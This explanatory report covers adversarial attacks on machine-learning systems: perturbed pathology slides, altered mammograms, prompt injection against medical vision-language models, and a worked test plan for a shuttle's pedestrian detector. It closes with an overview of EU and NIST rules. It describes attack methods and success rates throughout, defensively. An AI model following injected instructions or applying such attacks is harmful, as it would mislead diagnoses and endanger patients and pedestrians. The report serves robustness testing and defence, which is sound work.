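A small network trained to detect the attack did much better. It recognised 99.7% of altered image patches and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. These figures cover only static attacks. A program analyses a whole slide in many patches, so a clean slide of 10,000 patches would produce about 130 false alarms, and the hospital would need a rule for how many alarms count as an attack.

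### Models that read both images and text

Damage to individual patches does not always change the conclusion about a whole slide. Wang and colleagues tuned a pattern to the image-processing part of SlideChat, a vision-language model that answers questions about slides. SlideChat's accuracy at predicting whether a breast tumour responds to oestrogen fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but its accuracy over all tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. Even without an attack, a model that is right about half the time would be a poor guide to treatment.

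In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) tested one open medical model, MedGemma, and three general commercial models. They tried both image perturbation and prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text or the image.

| Model | Perturbation made on surrogates | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 37% | 38% |
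| GPT-5 | 44% | 57% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 17% | 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | 48% |

The success rates come from only 18 images of malignant lesions, so a single image changes a rate by almost six percentage points, and the ranking could easily change. The effect of tuning attacks to MedGemma is clearer. Attacks that used the model's parameters succeeded more than 80% of the time, about twice as often as those that used surrogates. Since the parameters are public, the higher figure is the better guide for a hospital that uses MedGemma unmodified.

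Attacks on written records can be easier to spot. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* (2025) describes an attack that replaces words in X-ray reports with words meant as synonyms. One altered report read "the lungs are brighten", which a doctor would surely question.

### What a clinician would notice

A faint perturbation leaves a tumour as visible to a radiologist as before, so the network's wrong answer will stand out if the radiologist reads the scan independently. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues therefore studied the harder case of an attacker who tries to deceive the radiologist as well.

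Researchers trained image generators to remove cancerous tissue from mammograms or insert it into normal ones, then tested the altered images on a diagnostic model. Of the 363 images the model had originally classified correctly, the alterations changed the diagnosis in 251, or 69.1%. Removing cancerous tissue changed the diagnosis in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting it did so in 209 of 319.

In these cases, the network may have read the altered picture correctly. If the attacker has erased the tumour, the picture shows no cancer even though the patient has it. The hospital has to find out that someone changed the file, because making the network more robust to small perturbations would not solve this problem.

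Zhou and colleagues asked five breast-imaging radiologists to pick out the altered images from a set in which half were genuine. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. The radiologists then studied 100 pairs of original and altered images and repeated the test with new images. Two improved, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced dropped from 44% to 27%.

The radiologist who caught 71% of the fakes also rejected about 6% of the genuine images. This did little harm in the study, but real tampering would presumably be rare. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, this radiologist would raise about 600 false alarms for every altered image. Routinely checking for fakes by eye is therefore impractical.

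The test left out things that would help in a clinic, such as earlier scans and the patient's history. But the radiologists knew that some images might be fake, which would make them more suspicious than usual. They also made no diagnoses, so the study doesn't measure how often a doctor would accept the network's wrong answer.

Review by a clinician protects patients best when the disease is visible and the clinician forms an opinion before seeing the network's answer. This takes away some of the time the network was supposed to save. Review offers much less protection in four situations:

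- **The system works alone.** In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first image-based system that can make a diagnosis, for diabetic eye disease, without a clinician's input.
- **The image is ambiguous.** Finlayson and colleagues note that specialists often disagree about borderline images, so a fraudster who alters only those is hard to catch.
- **The answer isn't visible in the image.** A pathologist can check the type of a tumour, but Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues point out that nobody can directly check a prediction of how a patient will respond to treatment. The error may show only much later.
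- **The clinician is the attacker.** A doctor who alters images to justify unnecessary operations won't report the discrepancy.

Checking the file itself covers more of these situations. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the scanner compute and store a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, as soon as it takes the picture. If the hospital has a motive to cheat, an independent party should keep the hash. The check would expose both a faint perturbation and an erased tumour, however well tuned the attack. It would miss tampering that happens before the image exists, such as a patterned patch on the camera's lens or, as Wang and colleagues suggest, a pattern manufactured into a glass slide.

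Wang and colleagues propose rescanning a suspicious glass slide. If the new image is clean, someone probably altered the stored file. If it isn't, scanning a known clean slide shows whether the fault is in the scanner or the suspicious slide.

### Attacks on systems in use

None of these studies documents an adversarial attack on a medical AI system in clinical use. The researchers attacked their own classifiers, downloadable foundation models and general commercial models. Wang and colleagues warn that even proprietary diagnostic products are at risk, but the models they attacked were all publicly available. The lack of a documented case is only weakly reassuring, because a successfully perturbed image looks normal, and a hospital that keeps no hash of the original may have nothing to compare it with.

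Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images accessible to outsiders on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Those images could help an attacker train a surrogate. To change a diagnosis, the attacker would also have to alter the scan file before the target network reads it.

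## What should be tested before deployment, and against which attacker?

Nobody has documented a tuned attack on a medical AI system in use, and most people who want to defraud an insurer or cause a crash have easier ways to do it. Manufacturers therefore have to decide whether to test for tuned attacks at all. Security researchers disagree about this, mainly because they disagree about who the attackers are.

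### The case that real attackers use simpler means

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need a change too faint to see, and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers will tolerate the cropping. Spammers build their images from scratch. Yet most research on defences assumed an attacker who is given a random image and may change it only slightly.

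The fraud that Finlayson and colleagues described in the same year comes closer to such an example, because a dishonest doctor has to submit the patient's own image and an insurer might examine it.

Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. Designing a subtle adversarial sign takes effort and expertise, and the attack may not transfer to the car's network. Knocking over a stop sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

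In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. A defence can also fail against changes it wasn't designed to resist. At the time, no one had broken the best-defended network for handwritten digits within its intended budget. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored that budget and altered only the background around each digit, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across a digit caused an error after a median of six queries.

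Whether a defence is worth its cost in ordinary accuracy depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose an undefended model has accuracy $a_0$ on ordinary inputs and $b_0$ under attack, and a defended model has $a_1$ and $b_1$. The defended model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than a share $p^*$ of all inputs:

$$p^{*}=\frac{a_0-a_1}{(a_0-a_1)+(b_1-b_0)}$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which this share was 7.1%. The CIFAR-10 figures for adversarial training give a similar result. If the ordinary network scores 95.3% without an attack and 0% under attack, and the defended one scores 89.7% and 59.5%, then $p^*$ is 5.6/65.1, or about 8.6%. Few products face that many attacks. But the formula counts all mistakes equally. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the share falls to about 0.9%.

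For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) obtained data from a security firm's neural network that detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the network was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small group of the others and found decades-old tricks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, puts the number of uncertain pages at 4,600 and lists the tricks as cropping, masking and blurring.

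In real systems, attackers also have to get past more than a single network. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and a spammer has to pass all of them. The early layers block attackers who send large numbers of queries, and the system's response is delayed, so the attacker can't easily tell which change helped.

Apruzzese and colleagues also object to measuring what an attack requires only by its number of queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, and query counts don't measure the hours they spent. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

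The title of their paper claims more than they can show about whether real attackers compute gradients. In their slides, the researchers wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about programs that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see these programs' gradients or easily query the programs, so simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

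### The case for testing the worst case anyway

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with part of their paper in a section of his own. He argues that the share of inputs that cause errors usually matters little to an attacker. It matters more whether the errors are easy to find and repeat, and whether other models share them. A single gradient step is enough to cause an error on most undefended networks, even though the inputs it produces are a tiny share of all possible inputs.

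This weakens the comparison with the knocked-over sign. A missing sign affects one junction until someone replaces it, but a pattern that fools one car may fool every car with the same software, wherever anyone prints it.

Worst-case tests can also expose faults that need no attacker. Carlini and colleagues argued that they can find failures too rare for random testing to catch. Stereo cameras, for example, can misjudge distance when they face a regularly striped fence. Gilmer and colleagues accept that errors found by optimisation "are still just errors" and worth removing. This reason for testing is strongest for attacks that use shapes, patterns and lighting, which also occur in ordinary streets, and much weaker for faint pixel noise, which almost never takes a harmful form by chance.

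Attacks are also getting cheaper and easier to carry out. An AI agent can try to break a published defence for less than four dollars, and the noise pattern that disabled several pathology models took only minutes to make. Attackers can run a program that computes gradients without knowing how to compute them themselves.

An attacker may not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could run much the same search as a gradient attack by trying random changes and keeping the best one. Square Attack already works this way and needs few queries against undefended classifiers. Evidence that criminals don't compute gradients therefore does little to show that they couldn't tune an attack.

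The falling price of computing doesn't help an attacker who has no copy of the target and no way to query it. For most products, Gilmer and Apruzzese are probably right that simple attacks deserve attention first. When a mistake could kill someone, though, a manufacturer has good reason to test against both simple and tuned attacks. A tuned test covers weaker attackers who have the same freedom to alter the input, but not an unskilled attacker who has more freedom to alter it. For example, a car that detects people carrying a carefully designed poster may still miss someone under a blanket.

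### Confirmed attacks on systems in use

Some people have fooled deployed models for gain:

| Target | Who attacked it | Method | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.me, a US identity-checking service, late 2020 | People trying to claim unemployment benefits | Masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, in more than 80,000 attempts | Attempted fraud |
| ID.me, case reported in 2022 | A New Jersey man, according to prosecutors | Wigs and fake driving licences | Part of a $2.5 million fraud scheme |
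| A local tax authority in China, from 2018 | Two people | A generated video of the victim's face | $77 million in fraud |
| A commercial phishing detector, July 2022 | Makers of phishing pages | Cropping, masking and blurring | Not reported |

The tax case shows why the definition of an adversarial attack matters. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, calls it "an adversarial attack", and AVID, another public database, lists it under "Adversarial Example". PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, describes attackers using an app to feed the video to the face-recognition service as if it came from a phone's camera. They supplied a false input on purpose, but the account doesn't mention any tuning to the network. A reliable check that the video came from a live camera would have stopped them, but training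 the network to withstand small perturbations probably would not have.

The catalogue also contains demonstrations that were not meant to cause harm. According to PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, computed adversarial examples with the target's own model and data and used them to fool the live service. This is the clearest case in these records of a white-box attack on a working product. MITRE's red team also fooled a commercial face-identification service with a physical disguise, which PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* labels an exercise. Vassilev and colleagues list similar demonstrations against malware detectors and an e-mail filter, and note that none led to attacks by criminals.

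Descriptions of these cases can obscure the difference. The *Case Studies Page* of an earlier version of the catalogue describes them as "real world attacks on production ML systems", but researchers and red teams carried out some of them. One entry concerns a badly configured code repository at the company Clearview AI, and nobody altered a model's input in that case.

Vassilev and colleagues write in their introduction that altered images have "caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into lanes going in the opposite direction". This refers to research, though out of context it could be read as a record of accidents. Their later section on real-world evasion covers face recognition, phishing pages and malware, but no vehicles.

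None of these records describes an injury. The recorded harm from the confirmed attacks was financial. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful failures, and by February 2023 had found no incident caused by adversarial examples, but that search is now more than three years old.

An attack enters such a database only if someone notices it. Investigators might find a strange poster after a crash, so the absence of known injuries is better evidence about roads than about hospitals.

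### Testing a pedestrian detector

Imagine a driverless shuttle bus that carries standing passengers through a town centre at 36 km/h. A network detects pedestrians in camera images 20 times a second. A tracker keeps a record of each pedestrian until the network has missed them 20 times in a row, and a planner brakes for anyone who steps into the road.

The test team starts with the hazard, which is that the shuttle hits someone who steps off the kerb. It then describes three levels of attacker:

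| Attacker | What the team tries | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rain, glare, umbrellas, costumes and unusual postures | Failures in normal service |
| Someone without technical skill | Blankets, large boxes, plain posters and pictures of people | Failures that anyone could cause |
| Someone with the shuttle's software | A printed pattern up to 60 centimetres square, carried by the pedestrian or fixed nearby | The worst failures the team can find within that limit |

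The attacker at the third level knows the network's parameters, the tracker's rule and the planner's code, but can't alter the shuttle's computers. Few attackers will know that much, but a manufacturer can't be sure that its software will stay secret for as long as the shuttle is in service.

The team tunes its patterns to the whole shuttle. An attack tuned only to hide the pedestrian in as many frames as possible may never cause 20 misses in a row. An attack tuned to the tracker concentrates on the second just before the pedestrian steps out, during which the shuttle travels ten metres. The tracker's rule has no useful gradient, so the team needs a smooth approximation of it or a random search.

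A good objective for this search is the speed at which the shuttle hits the pedestrian. If the shuttle detects someone in its path at distance $d$, takes time $t$ to react and then brakes at rate $b$ from speed $v$, it hits them at

$$v_{\text{hit}}=\sqrt{v^2-2b(d-vt)}$$

The formula applies while $d$ is greater than $vt$ and the value under the root is positive. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a late detection has these results:

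| Distance at detection | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 15 metres | No impact |
| 13 metres | 7 km/h |
| 10 metres | 23 km/h |
| 5 metres | 36 km/h |

The difference between 13 and ten metres is only six video frames.

The team tunes its patterns on 200 simulated crossings and scores them on 300 others with different streets, people and weather. Gilmer and colleagues suggest a stricter test for defences, which leaves whole kinds of change out of training. For example, the shuttle's network might be trained on posters and shown patterned umbrellas only in the test.

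All the attacks should get the same amount of computing. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) warn in *AttackBench* that researchers often compare attacks under different settings and with different numbers of calls to the target, which can unfairly favour one attack.

The team then increases the effort and watches the results. For the strongest pattern, they might look like this:

| Simulated runs used for tuning | Collisions in 300 test crossings |
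|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 15 |
| 4,000 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 26 |
| 16,000 | 26 |

If the team had stopped at 1,000 runs, it would have reported a collision rate of 2% instead of almost 9%. The levelling off is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the search has found the worst pattern. Yao and colleagues showed this with their longer search on the network with a hidden gradient.

The team therefore also checks for the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. One sign is that patterns made on a surrogate cause more collisions than patterns made with the shuttle's own parameters. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion, because the system appears more robust against the stronger attacker.

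Different patterns may succeed at different crossings. Suppose the three best patterns cause collisions at 26, 17 and 11 of the 300 crossings, and at 38 crossings at least one of the three causes a collision. The patterns' average success rate is 6%, but 12.7% of the crossings are vulnerable. The team should report the higher figure, because an attacker can choose the pattern that suits the place. It should also report how many collisions happen with no pattern and with a random one, so that readers can tell how much the tuning contributed.

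Even if the shuttle avoids every collision in 300 trials of a pattern, that pattern could still cause collisions at just under 1% of crossings. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no collisions in 300 independent trials is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The result also covers only the patterns that the team tried.

After these closed-loop simulations, the team should repeat the worst cases on a track, with a printed pattern, a moving dummy and different lighting. It should also separately test attacks that make the shuttle brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, since a sudden stop could throw standing passengers to the floor.

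Each result should include the money, equipment, computing and working hours the attack required, as Apruzzese and colleagues recommend. A pattern that took an expert six months to make may call for a different response from one that took a student an afternoon.

If the shuttle fails the test, the manufacturer could change other parts of the system instead of the network. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such changes may solve the problem. For example, the manufacturer could limit the shuttle to 20 km/h. It would then stop in just over five metres, so detecting a pedestrian at ten metres would be early enough. The manufacturer could also add a separate program that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle. The team would then have to tune new attacks to both sensors.

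The team should do the same after every update to the network, the camera or the planner. The old pattern is a useful starting point, but its failure is little evidence that the updated system is safe, as the retrained attacks on KataGo showed. The team should also start some searches from scratch, since an update may create a weakness that the old pattern doesn't exploit.

Vassilev and colleagues believe such tests are useful even though they can't prove a system safe, because they can prevent many attacks and make the rest too difficult for most attackers. But most protections come without a proof, so organisations that trust a model with high-stakes decisions may need other precautions.

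### What laws and guidance require

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act sets a binding rule on adversarial examples for "high-risk" systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and manufacturers may use backup systems or fail-safe plans. They must also resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses. Required protections include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

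Article 15 doesn't say how a manufacturer should test these measures. It sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, and it doesn't require adaptive attacks. A regulator might reject a test that used only a static attack, because protection must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the text doesn't exclude such a test. Manufacturers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article has no similar rule for accuracy under attack, so a buyer may see only the higher figure.

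The article leaves some of this for later, requiring the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in the provisions and hope their analysis will help those writing the detailed standards.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Article 15 affects cars and aircraft only indirectly, through their own approval laws, so the imagined shuttle's manufacturer would have to look mainly to vehicle rules.

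In NIST's guide, Vassilev and colleagues write that developers need to evaluate protections against strong adaptive attacks, because many published defences passed weak tests and then failed. But the guide is voluntary, and they don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, since that depends on the use.

A hospital or transport operator can make adaptive testing a condition of purchase without waiting for the law to require it. It can also ask for the threat model, the amount of computing power used and the worst result for each test case.
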